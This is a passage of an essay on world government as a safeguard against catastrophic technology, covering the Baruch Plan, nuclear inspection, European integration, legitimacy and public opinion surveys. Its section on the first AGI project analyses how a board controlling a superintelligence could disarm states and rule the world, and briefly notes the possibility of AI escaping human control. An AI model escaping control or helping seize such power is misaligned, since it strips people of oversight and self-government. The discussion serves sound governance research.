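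The consultants didn't believe that inspectors alone could stop a determined cheat. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the consultants wanted the authority to own and run the world's uranium mines and all its dangerous atomic plants. The authority would spread the plants among many countries so that no state would hold all of them if the scheme broke down.

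President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, so he changed it. He gave private companies a larger part in mining and added punishments for cheating. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech of 14 June. His version of the authority would have:

- surveyed the world's uranium and thorium continuously and controlled the supply;
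- managed every plant that made bomb material in dangerous quantities, and owned what it produced;
- held the sole right to do research on atomic explosives;
- licensed and inspected less dangerous work, such as research reactors, which countries could run themselves.

This division of work would have made inspection easier, because inspectors wouldn't have had to guess at anyone's intentions. Only the authority could lawfully have run a dangerous plant, so one run by anyone else would have been a violation, whatever its owner said it was for.

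Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a plan that took the steps in a different order.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps | Set up the authority and survey uranium supplies | Ban atomic weapons |
| Existing bombs | America gives them up once the controls work | America destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Punishment | Fixed penalties that no great power can veto | Each state punishes violations under its own laws |
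| Security Council veto | Abolished for atomic violations | Kept |

Each government wanted the other to give up its main advantage first, which was the bomb for America and secrecy for the Soviet Union. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that under Baruch's plan the Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium and research, after which America could decide whether to continue. Under Gromyko's plan, America would have destroyed its bombs before anyone checked whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

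The two sides argued most about the veto. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block a punishment, and Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a state that broke the atomic treaty. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, with or without a vote. They were right about the plan as Baruch presented it, because it gave the authority no army that could defeat a great power. Russell's world authority would have had such an army, but neither government offered to create it.

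Kihss (1946), in *1946: Creating the Postwar World*, reported the commission's vote on 30 December. Ten members supported a report that included Baruch's main demands, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* says the plan was a dead letter by early 1947.

### Why the plan failed

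Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, before the talks began. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from Stalin's files, shows that he still followed the negotiations closely. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, after one of his delegation's scientific advisers had warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject all checks. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't give up his.

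The Americans were hardly more committed. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 Truman's administration had lost any hope it once had and was negotiating for propaganda. American leaders wanted the bomb to make up for the larger Soviet army in Europe. Many also expected their monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to a car. The monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

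Better diplomacy probably wouldn't have saved the plan, because inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb. Arms control often involves this conflict between openness and security, which is worst when one side already has the weapon. However, Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing too much from a single case. They mention one historian's suggestion that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

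Although the Baruch Plan failed, it is some evidence that countries could form a world government by agreement. Less than a year after Hiroshima, the only country with atomic bombs officially proposed to give them up to an international authority. But a world war and the destruction of two cities had made radical proposals seem reasonable, and a new technology might cause a much larger disaster without any such warning.

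### What nuclear inspection has achieved since

The United Nations dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957, and *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* describes it as much weaker than the authority proposed in 1946. It doesn't own the world's uranium or run its nuclear power plants. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most states have promised not to build nuclear weapons and have agreed to let the agency check their civilian nuclear material. The treaty allowed the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons to keep them.

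This modest arrangement has done better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. In 1992 the agency found signs in its samples that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. In 1993 inspectors began confirming that South Africa had dismantled its six bombs. American pressure and promises of protection also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons by persuading countries such as South Korea and Taiwan to stop pursuing them.

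Inspection has failed in two ways. Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were regularly visiting one of the sites involved, and they learned its size only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. In North Korea, inspectors found the evidence, but nobody forced the government to comply. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

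Iran's experience shows that the Soviet Union's fear of inspection wasn't entirely unreasonable. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including some that inspectors had been visiting. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Whether or not the inspections helped anyone choose the targets, a state that expects an attack has good reason to keep inspectors away.

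### Growing a federation

States might find it easier to hand over power a little at a time. The European Union is the best example. In 1951 France, West Germany, Italy and three smaller neighbours agreed to place their coal and steel under a common High Authority. Like Baruch's plan, this put the raw materials of war under shared control, but all six states accepted it. They later created a common market, and their common court ruled that European law overrides national law. The Union now has 27 members. On many subjects, 15 governments representing at least 65 per cent of the Union's people can bind the other 12.

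Western Europe adopted a small part of Baruch's plan. The European Atomic Energy Community, founded in 1957, formally owns the plutonium and enriched uranium in its members' civilian industries, and its inspectors track these materials. Plant owners may still use them, and France's nuclear weapons are exempt.

Europe is a much weaker precedent for pooling military power. In 1954 the French parliament rejected a treaty for a common European army, and 70 years later EU members still control their own forces. Decisions on foreign policy and defence generally require unanimity, and any member may leave, as Britain did in 2020. The founders were also neighbouring democracies under American protection. China, Russia and the United States have no stronger outside power to protect them while they learn to trust each other.

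A growing federation can also frighten the countries outside it. In 2013 Russia pressed Ukraine not to sign an association agreement with the European Union. Ukraine's president complied, protesters drove him from office, and Russia seized Crimea. Other causes contributed, including Russian fears about NATO. But a federation that kept expanding would eventually reach countries that saw it as a threat, and some of them would have nuclear weapons.

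The political scientist Alexander Wendt argued in 2003 that a world state is inevitable all the same. He thinks people and groups want others to recognise them as equals and will fight if they don't. As long as states remain separate, they also develop more destructive weapons, so these fights become harder to bear. Wendt expects the world to pass through five stages:

1. a system of states that accept few limits on what they do to each other;
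2. a society of states that respect each other's sovereignty;
3. a world society in which states settle disputes peacefully and individuals have rights too;
4. collective security, in which every state helps to defend any state under attack;
5. a world state.

He thinks every stage before the last is unstable because somebody still lacks secure recognition. His world state would need a shared monopoly of legitimate force and the ability to act as one, but not a central army or a single decision-making body.

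The main criticism is that Wendt treats the end of the process as if it guaranteed the steps towards it. Another political scientist, Vaughn Shannon, replied that this leaves too little room for people's choices. Leaders can understand how terrible a war would be and still refuse to give up their states' independence. Nuclear weapons may have made separate states more stable, since rivals have deterred each other for decades without uniting. Even if Wendt is right, a world state might not come before a weapon that makes one necessary.

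### Conquest and the fear of it

A sufficiently strong state could impose a world government without anyone's agreement. The clearest precedent for such dominance is ancient China, where the king of Qin conquered six rival states between 230 and 221 BC. He replaced their kingdoms with a central administration and standardised writing, weights and measures. Yan, one of the threatened states, sent an assassin who nearly killed him in 227 BC. Rebels brought down the dynasty within a few years of his death, although later rulers united China again.

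The United States had its best opportunity between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had atomic bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe list Russell and several American generals and writers who wanted to use or threaten force before the Soviet Union could build a bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the United States would bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan.

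Truman's government never went to war to create a world government. The public was tired of war, the army had shrunk, and America had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947. The Soviet Union would probably have responded by occupying much of Europe for at least a year. Zaidi and Dafoe estimate that millions of Soviet people would have died, along with hundreds of thousands or more in allied countries. Today the victims could retaliate with thousands of nuclear warheads, so such a war could itself devastate civilisation.

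A state may also start a war because it expects to lose its independence later. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give the example of missile defence. If one nuclear power were about to become safe from retaliation, its rivals might attack while their own missiles could still get through. The leading power might also be tempted to attack if a rival were overtaking it. This danger affects every route to world government, because even an agreement or a federation might look like conquest to a government that didn't trust the people who would run it.

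### The first project to build AGI

Straus expects a machine to found a world government by its own decision. *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how the people in charge of the machine might become the government instead. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, published this short note in January as work in progress.

Someone has to decide what rules the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) will follow. The obvious choice is to let the project's governing board make the final decision when the rules are unclear or need changing. The board would then control the AGI and the more advanced systems that the AGI helped to build.

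If rapid progress then soon led to a superintelligence, the board could gain an overwhelming lead over the rest of the world. It might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, quickly build its own army, disarm other states without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a superintelligence. The board could choose to share its power, but nobody could force it to. It would then be a world government in practice.

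Forethought presents this as one possibility among several. Progress might slow and competitors might catch up, the AI might escape human control, or states might manage the change together. The outcome depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how much the project relies on outsiders such as chip suppliers. Forethought admits that nobody knows any of this yet, but it thinks the possibility is serious enough to plan for.

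A simple model shows why a head start might matter more than usual. In ordinary exponential growth, a leader who is always a year ahead stays ahead by the same ratio. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider growth that keeps accelerating, so that an economy's size after time t is e raised to the power t². If country A is one unit of time ahead of country B, then

A ÷ B = e^((t + 1)² − t²) = e^(2t + 1)

A is about 2.7 times as large as B at the start, 20 times as large after one unit of time, and nearly 150 times as large after two. But this assumes that B never copies A and that A never runs into an obstacle. So far, competitors have caught up with leading AI models fairly quickly, as Nielsen pointed out about GPT-3, and the argument works only if that changes.

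Whether the project could become a world government also depends on who runs it. Forethought considers a private company least likely to become one, because its government has far more physical force and could take the company over. A national project would be harder to stop, although other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment unless they got a copy of the AI. A group of countries would be in the strongest position because it would have more military power and fewer potential enemies, and could include the whole chip supply chain.

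### How Forethought would design the project

Forethought weakly prefers six features in an AGI project that might turn into a world government. It claims only that this possibility makes each feature more attractive, and other considerations could still outweigh them.

Forethought would rather have governments than a company in charge of building AGI. A privately built AGI might obey the chief executive, who could then become a dictator, or serve the largest shareholders, a small part of society. Nobody designed company boards to control political power. Forethought also expects that a government would seize a successful private project and then have to make its arrangements in a hurry.

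It argues that several governments would be better than one, because the others could resist if one became authoritarian and because more people would have a stake in the project. But it argues that those governments should be democracies, and it doesn't recommend including every country, partly because the United States would have to give up a great deal of power in a global democracy and might go ahead alone instead.

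Forethought also argues that including everyone would add less than it seems. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number by 100 million, while going from several hundred million to 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. Comparing multiples makes sense if the aim is to include a variety of moral views, since the first hundred million people probably hold most of the views that exist. It makes much less sense if each person has a right to be heard, because going from 800 million people to 8 billion includes another 7.2 billion, nine times as many as going from one to 800 million.

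Two further reasons are more controversial. Forethought notes that most beings whose interests matter would have no vote under either system, because they are animals, digital minds or people not yet born. It also worries that a global democracy might choose an authoritarian government. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join. But people who would accept a strong leader at home might not want a foreign one to rule the world.

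The arrangement should also be temporary, because designing a world government is very hard and people might do it better later with AI's help. Forethought cites Intelsat as a precedent. This international satellite organisation began in 1964 under interim agreements and replaced them in 1973. Its members could insist on new terms because they remained independent states. A board that controlled a superintelligence could refuse to renegotiate, so this is the least convincing of the six proposals.

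Each country would get a weighted share of the votes, which would then stay fixed. If every person had one vote, a country could gain control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens, or by using artificial wombs and robot carers. If every country had one vote, Forethought says, around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. The true number is probably closer to 60, because only about 60 members of the United Nations have fewer than 3.4 million people, a hundredth of the US population. Forethought accepts the drawback that, with fixed votes, if one country's population grew tenfold and the others' didn't, each of its citizens would have a tenth of their original voting power.

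Finally, countries outside the project would receive large benefits and credible assurances that it would respect their independence. Without these, they might steal the AI, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb the project. But it would be difficult to make the assurances credible, because a country has little reason to rely on a promise that the other side will soon be strong enough to break.

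### Agreement with the help of AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two ways very rapid growth could lead to a global government. One country or coalition might become stronger than the rest of the world combined, as in Forethought's account. Or the major powers might agree to stronger common institutions to manage new technologies and avoid a race. America and China have not yet agreed to anything like this.

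AI could make such an agreement easier than it was in 1946. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two governments could let AI delegates examine their secrets and negotiate for them. The delegates would report only the final deal and forget everything else. An automated army could also be programmed to follow a treaty, and other states could check that it did. These methods might ease the conflict between openness and security that helped defeat the Baruch Plan. But nobody has built a system that rival great powers would trust with their military secrets, and each would worry that the other had tampered with it.

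### Knowing which research is dangerous

A world government would achieve little if it banned the wrong research. Baruch wanted the authority he proposed to lead the world in atomic science, because inspectors who knew less than the people they inspected wouldn't recognise a new danger. He also expected the line between dangerous and harmless work to move, and Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that tracking it would be one of the authority's main jobs.

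Even the best experts of the time were partly wrong about which materials were safe. The consultants believed that the authority could "denature" uranium and plutonium, treating them so that countries could use them in power plants but not in bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that this isn't really possible. If states had adopted the original plan, the authority might have handed out bomb material believing it was safe.

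Atomic energy was also an unusually easy case, because it depended on a few rare materials. Biologists use much the same equipment to study a vaccine and to make a virus more dangerous. An AI model that designs medicines may also design poisons. A world authority would therefore have to judge particular experiments, often before anyone knew the results.

A world government would need excellent scientists to protect against technological catastrophe, and would have to let some of them work on the dangerous subjects. One of them could misuse that work, as the anthrax letters of 2001 suggest. A government that grew out of the first AGI project would at least begin with the best AI advice available, but it would have to rely on that AI when deciding whether AI was dangerous.

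### Finding secret work

Nuclear work leaves physical traces that inspectors can look for, which may not be true of other technologies. A cotton cloth wiped across a surface can pick up particles that show whether somebody has enriched uranium nearby, sometimes years afterwards. A large AI data centre is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. A small biology laboratory is easier to hide, and anyone with a suitable computer can run a copied AI model.

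A world government with a monopoly on military force would still have an advantage over the inspectors of 1946, because states would no longer need to fear that inspections would help an enemy attack them. It could search a suspicious building without the local government's permission, but it would still have to know which building to search.

Policing laboratories is much more practical than policing everybody, as long as the dangerous work requires a laboratory. Suppose that the world has 100,000 laboratories and ten of them are secretly doing forbidden work. A screening system catches 99 per cent of the guilty laboratories and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent ones. It would flag about 1,010 laboratories, including about ten guilty ones, and a world agency could probably visit them all. If the same system screened 8.3 billion people, it would wrongly flag about 83 million.

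### Acting in time

A distant bureaucracy might understand a danger and still respond too slowly. Battaglia, Mei and Dumas (2018) argue in *Systems of Global Governance in the Era of Human-Machine Convergence* that rules always lag behind the things they govern. Officials can't be confident about a rule until they have seen how a technology works in practice, and by then people are using it in ways nobody foresaw. A world government would face the same delay as a national one, and it would probably have more people to consult.

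The problem gets worse if AI speeds up research but people continue to think at the same pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's history happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would then have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that his colleagues would have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours. Ordinary procedures can also waste time. In 2020 American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because they had to give at least 15 days' notice.

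Baruch proposed settling as much as possible in advance, with penalties that took effect without debate. He estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants could make a bomb within a year, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Automatic penalties work much better for an offence that is easy to define, such as seizing a plant, than for a new kind of experiment, because nobody can write a rule for an experiment until somebody has thought of it.

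A world government could instead let local officials stop dangerous work immediately, while a slower body decided within a fixed time whether to ban it. Health inspectors can similarly close a restaurant before a court hears the case. A restaurant can usually reopen after a few days, but wrongly suspending a vaccine trial could lead to many deaths. If the suspension applied worldwide, no other country could continue the trial and show that the officials were wrong.

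## By what right a world government would rule

Even a world government that spotted every danger in time would have to explain why people should obey it. It could claim that people had agreed to its rule, that they had a fair share in its decisions, or that it did so much good that they ought to accept it anyway. Ghassim and Pauli (2024), in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, call a right to rule "input" legitimacy when it comes from letting people take part and "output" legitimacy when it comes from results.

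Consent is the hardest of these to obtain. Hardly anyone signs a contract with the state he is born in, so John Locke argued that people silently consent by staying. David Hume replied in 1748 that a man who wakes up on a ship at sea doesn't accept the captain's authority just because he doesn't jump overboard. Today some people can at least move to another state, but nobody could escape a world government by moving, so staying would not show that they consented to it.

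Governments could agree on their people's behalf by signing a treaty. But a dictator's signature is poor evidence of what his subjects want.

### How far results can replace agreement

Those who want a world government for the sake of survival justify its authority mostly by its results. They can argue that if the alternative is a billion deaths, nobody can reasonably object to the authority that prevents them. Most people accept this reasoning on a small scale. For example, firefighters may knock down a house to stop a city fire from spreading, whether or not the owner agrees.

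But firefighters may do only what the fire makes necessary, and they have to leave when it is out. By the same reasoning, an authority that existed to prevent engineered plagues could inspect laboratories, but it would have no right to run schools or choose a religion. It would also have to show that gentler measures would fail. That is easy when everyone can see the danger, but much harder if the authority must act before most people notice it.

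It is also unclear when the authority would have to give up power. In Bostrom's story of the easily made atomic bomb, the danger begins when somebody discovers the method and ends when people can afford adequate protection, or when civilisation has declined so far that nobody can make the bomb. If neither happens, the emergency is permanent. His general argument gives even less reason to expect an end, since the next invention might always be a black ball.

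Emergency powers often last longer than intended. Egypt declared a state of emergency after the assassination of President Sadat in 1981 and kept it until 2012. A world authority would have a further problem, because decades without a catastrophe would look the same whether it had prevented one or there had been none to prevent. Its officials would know more than anyone else about the remaining danger, but they would also have the most to lose by declaring it over.

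Bostrom admits that to survive a black ball, the world would need a reliable way to prevent devastation, but not necessarily one "using only fully legitimate means". His argument follows from a single consideration, and he accepts that legitimacy may be desirable for other reasons. He also expects some people to see a world government as less legitimate than a national one, because it would be further removed from individuals and from peoples with a common culture.

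I doubt that legitimacy is so easy to separate from results.

 

Police depend on people reporting what they see, as neighbours did when they complained about the smell from Aum's building. People who regard a government as a usurper are less likely to help it, and some will fight it, which is the danger Ćirković sees in heavy surveillance.

### Kant's warning and Rawls's use of it

The philosopher Immanuel Kant made the best-known objection to a world state in 1795. He thought separate states live in a condition of war even when they aren't fighting, but he preferred this to uniting them under one power. In the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, he argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows. A government of the whole world would become a "soulless despotism", stifle whatever was good in people, and finally collapse into anarchy. He hoped instead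 for peace maintained by a balance between vigorous, competing states.

Elsewhere in the same essay, which Ian Johnston translated in 2012 as *On Perpetual Peace*, Kant sounds much more favourable to world government. He says the only rational way for states to escape lawlessness is to accept common laws, as individuals do, and so form a growing state of nations that eventually includes everyone. Since states don't want this, he settles for a league that prevents war.

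The American political philosopher John Rawls adopted the warning in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He expected a world government to be either a global despotism or a fragile empire in which regions and peoples kept fighting for their freedom. He therefore worked out principles for a society of separate peoples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *World Government* calls this kind of objection the "tyranny argument" and cites Kenneth Waltz, a scholar of international relations who similarly feared endless civil wars.

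In *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, Kleingeld disputes the reading of Kant that Rawls relied on. She argues that Kant saw the voluntary league as a step towards a world federation, which remained his ideal. If she is right, Kant can be cited against forcing states into a union, but not against a union they choose. Bostrom's argument allows a superpower to impose its will on everybody, which this reading of Kant would rule out.

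Kant wrote when a letter could take weeks to cross Europe. Modern communications make a world government less likely to lose control of distant provinces, but modern surveillance makes the despotism he feared easier to imagine. Ghassim and Pauli report a different answer from the philosopher Robert Goodin, who says critics are attacking a centralised world state that nobody proposes any more, since most plans are now federal. His reply is good when the federation's job is to limit carbon emissions, but it is no more convincing than Crawford's appeal to subsidiarity when the job is to guard against an engineered plague.

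### A share for everyone affected

Defenders of global democracy argue that the people a decision affects should share in making it. The political theorist David Held pointed out in 1995 that many decisions that shape people's lives are now made above the level of the state. Without democratic control at that level, people lose some control over their own lives. He and Daniele Archibugi called their answer "cosmopolitan democracy". Citizens might elect a world parliament, vote directly on proposals as the Swiss do, or serve in assemblies whose members are drawn by lot.

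The principle that people should have a say in decisions that affect them counts against the present system of separate states as well as against a world dictatorship. A nuclear war between two states could cause famine in countries that had no say in either state's policy. A laboratory that makes a virus more contagious endangers people everywhere, but only its own government can regulate it.

The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it is often hard to apply, because nobody knows whom a decision will affect until they know what the decision is. Somebody must therefore choose the voters first. This problem largely disappears for dangers to the whole world, such as a plague, which could reach anyone, so everyone alive should have a vote. But the people a plague would prevent from being born can't vote at all. Votes also don't reflect how much a decision affects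 each person. A ban on research might do most voters no harm but lead to the deaths of a few patients, yet each would have one vote.

Some supporters of a world authority don't insist on democracy. Ghassim and Pauli mention Deudney, who proposes a limited union in which states restrain one another and deal only with the gravest threats to security. Such a union may be enough for dismantling nuclear weapons, which governments own, but it would be harder to defend if it began to watch private citizens.

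### Seats for eight billion people

If a world parliament had 1,000 members for 8 billion people, each would represent 8 million, compared with about 760,000 for a member of the US House of Representatives. A world member who spent one minute with each constituent, around the clock, would need 15 years to meet them all.

The harder problem is how to divide the seats between countries. India has about 1.4 billion people and Iceland about 400,000. The table shows how many seats each would get under three rules, assuming 193 member states, as in the United Nations. The last column compares seats per person.

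| Rule | India's seats | Iceland's seats | An Icelander's share compared with an Indian's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 175 | 0.05 | Equal |
| One state, one vote | 5.2 | 5.2 | 3,500 times as large |
| Half the seats by each rule | 90 | 2.6 | About 100 times as large |

Under one person, one vote, Iceland would have to share a member with 19 other countries of its size, and the seven most populous countries would have just over half the seats. Under one state, one vote, the 97 smallest countries, with less than 5 per cent of the world's people, would have a majority. The compromise gives Iceland a voice but is still far from treating people equally. Forethought's fixed, weighted votes would raise the same difficulty.

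Bummel's *International Poll* describes another compromise, which is to keep one chamber for governments and add a second for elected members. If a law needed a majority in both, the 97 smallest states could block it in one chamber and members from the seven largest countries could block it in the other. This would protect both groups from being outvoted, but it might stop the parliament from acting in an emergency.

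China would have about 175 seats, roughly as many as India, but it scores 11 out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties in Ghassim and Pauli's data. Unless China held free elections, its government would in practice choose who filled those seats. Excluding its members would leave more than a sixth of humanity without representation.

### What people say in surveys

Critics and supporters of world government have tended to assume that most people oppose it. Ghassim and Pauli tested this between 2017 and 2021 with online surveys of more than 42,000 people in 17 countries, including China, India, Russia and the United States. They used quotas to make each national sample resemble the country's population.

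They randomly assigned respondents to groups that considered different proposals. One group gave its opinion of a "world government" with no further description. Others considered a world government that was democratic, one that was limited to global issues, or one that was both. In the democratic version, people would be represented through free and fair elections or other kinds of participation. The global-issues version would have "the right and the power" to deal with problems such as climate change, poverty and war, while national governments kept control of everything else. In 2021 Ghassim and Pauli added versions that gave the coronavirus pandemic as the example.

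| Version | Support, each country counting equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Pandemic | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic, global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Democratic, pandemic | 72% | 74% |

China and India have about two-thirds of the combined population of the 17 countries, so roughly 2,300 respondents there determine about two-thirds of the population-weighted result.

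Ghassim and Pauli infer what people cared about by comparing support for different versions of a world government. With countries weighted equally, making the government democratic added 19 percentage points to support, limiting it to global issues added 18, and doing both added only 21. Many people apparently wanted some reassurance, and either change was enough. They may accept good results as a substitute for a vote, or they may have liked the limit on the government's power more than the good it might do, since the global-issues version left national governments in charge of everything else.

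Support was generally higher in more populous, poorer, less free or less powerful countries. Ghassim and Pauli suggest that people in weaker countries hope for more influence, while people in richer ones fear having to share their wealth. In the United States, 55 per cent opposed even the democratic version limited to global issues, and 70 per cent opposed the version with no description. Nearly a third of the American sample gave no answer, compared with 1 per cent or less in every other country except Britain, where the survey offered "don't know" as a choice.

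According to Bummel, YouGov asked people in 15 countries in a 2023 poll about a world parliament that would represent countries by population and could sometimes pass binding laws. On average, 60 per cent were in favour and 22 per cent against, but in the United States 38 per cent were in favour and 42 per cent against.

*Global Public Opinion on a World Parliament* (Democracy Without Borders, 2026) reports the largest poll, which covered more than 117,000 people in 101 countries in September 2025. Of respondents, 40 per cent supported a citizen-elected world parliament, 27 per cent opposed it and 33 per cent were neutral. Democracy Without Borders campaigns for such a parliament but warns that opinions could change considerably if the idea became better known. All 16 countries where opponents outnumbered supporters were free democracies.

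The lower support in 2025 doesn't show that people changed their minds. Ghassim and Pauli offered no neutral answer, so people without a firm opinion had to lean one way or skip the question. When they described a democratic world government that would deal with global issues, 69% supported it, including 28% who only "somewhat" supported it.

### Whether an answer amounts to consent

People who said they supported a costly global climate scheme may well have meant it. *Public International Redistribution in High Income Countries* (2025) describes a list experiment that other researchers used to check this. Participants said how many items on a list they supported, without saying which ones, and the researchers compared the answers for lists with and without the scheme. They found no sign that people had exaggerated their support to make a good impression.

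But people can sincerely support the idea of a world government without agreeing to a particular one. Farrar's *Who wants a world Parliament?* (2026) points out that the answers to the 2025 poll might have been different if the question had mentioned overruling national governments. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025) found that most people in 34 countries wanted nations to cooperate even if it meant compromising on some national interests, but a treaty could achieve that without a world government. None of these questions was about wearing a camera or letting foreign police search people's homes.

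Support can also disappear once there is a real proposal. Polls had found that clear majorities in France and the Netherlands supported the idea of a European constitution, but in 2005 voters in both countries rejected the actual text.

Even if 72 per cent of humanity agreed to a world government in a referendum, more than 2 billion people would not have agreed. In a national vote, the losers usually accept the result because they already think of themselves as one people with the winners. Americans who voted against a world government might see no reason why a majority in Asia should decide for them.

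The surveys show that public opinion is a weaker obstacle to world government than many writers assumed. The results would justify drafting a constitution and asking people to vote on it, but not setting up a government without that vote.

### Who decides what the danger is

People can consent to a remedy only if they have a fair description of the danger. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that a small, unrepresentative group in the study of existential risk, which covers human extinction and comparable disasters, has too much influence over how the dangers are described and which remedies are proposed. Most of the field's researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors provide much of its funding.

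Cremer and Kemp call the field's dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach". It combines three beliefs:

- Technology should help people become something better than human.
- The best future contains the greatest total amount of well-being.
- Effects on the very distant future usually matter most.

Cremer and Kemp think few people hold all three beliefs, which affect what counts as a catastrophe. Under Bostrom's early definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it never reached the highest possible level of technology, even if people lived fairly and sustainably for another billion years. Cremer and Kemp also warn of "response risk", the danger that a remedy for catastrophe will itself do great harm.

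Their objection affects only part of the argument for a world government. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is about catastrophes that would kill more than a billion people or cause a long economic collapse, and a person needn't be a techno-utopian to want to avoid either. But he rejects permanently halting technological development partly because he would count stagnation as an existential catastrophe. Someone content with today's technology might choose such a halt over worldwide surveillance, if a halt were possible.

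Cremer and Kemp argue that the field is deliberately gaining influence, in answer to the objection that scholars only offer ideas and don't govern anybody. A report by the UN Secretary-General has discussed existential risks, Boris Johnson cited the philosopher Toby Ord while he was prime minister, and a think tank passes researchers' advice to the British government.

Another reply is that an unrepresentative group can still be right. Cremer and Kemp accept this and admit that nobody knows how many people would agree with the techno-utopians if asked. Virologists are also unrepresentative, and their expertise is a good reason to trust their estimate of how dangerous a virus is, but not to let them decide how much freedom everyone else should give up to avoid it.

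Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley gave a partial answer in 2023. They argued that the benefits to people alive today are enough to justify governments spending much more on preventing catastrophes, and that democracies shouldn't impose much larger sacrifices for the sake of the distant future. Their case for prevention doesn't depend on most techno-utopian beliefs, but it supports public spending much more clearly than it supports a world government.

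Cremer and Kemp want a wider range of people to judge the risks and the proposed responses, including through public deliberation. An assembly drawn by lot would suit this, because random selection would stop any elite from keeping the seats for long. In an assembly of 100, about 17 or 18 members would come from India, while Iceland would have a 1 in 200 chance of having a member. The members would still depend on experts to explain the danger. If the details could help someone build a weapon, the assembly would have to hear them in secret, and everybody else would have to trust its judgement.

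## Whether such power could be checked or undone

People who vote for a world government might come to regret it, and so might their grandchildren, who never voted on it. They could expect no help from abroad, which has often brought bad governments down.

### How the worst regimes of the last century ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers how long a tyranny could last. He calls a government totalitarian if it tries to remake human nature, using terror, a single party and control of the economy. Authoritarian governments, which seek only to stay in power, are far more common and have lasted much longer. By the estimates he cites, totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, about 65 million of them in Maoist China.

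The main totalitarian regimes were short-lived, and Caplan asks whether this was inevitable or lucky. He admits that there are very few cases, since the Soviet bloc collapsed together and counts as roughly one, but he thinks most of the evidence suggests luck. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war, and Hitler's generals had favoured a less aggressive policy. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Poverty didn't bring down their systems either, because communist rule was very secure while millions starved, and the reforms began when conditions were comparatively good.

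Caplan argues that these regimes changed because they chose the wrong successors. Khrushchev freed most of Stalin's slave labourers and told the party that Stalin had been a tyrant. Deng Xiaoping allowed something close to private farming. Gorbachev began with moderate reforms and lost control of them. Caplan thinks leaders lost faith largely because they could compare their countries with freer ones, where people were obviously richer and happier. Senior officials were the most likely to see those countries for themselves.

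A dictator could prevent such comparisons by closing the borders, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But a closed country learns little from foreigners, falls behind, and may eventually become easy to conquer. A totalitarian world government would face neither danger, because there would be no better country for its officials to visit and its economy could stagnate for centuries without anybody overtaking it. Hanson also worries about stagnation under a government that has no competitors.

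Caplan doubts that surveillance would make a tyranny last longer, even though a system like the High-tech Panopticon could catch rebels at their first conversation, before they could organise. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, without surveillance on that scale. The real threat to the government came from sceptics inside the party who kept quiet until they reached the top.

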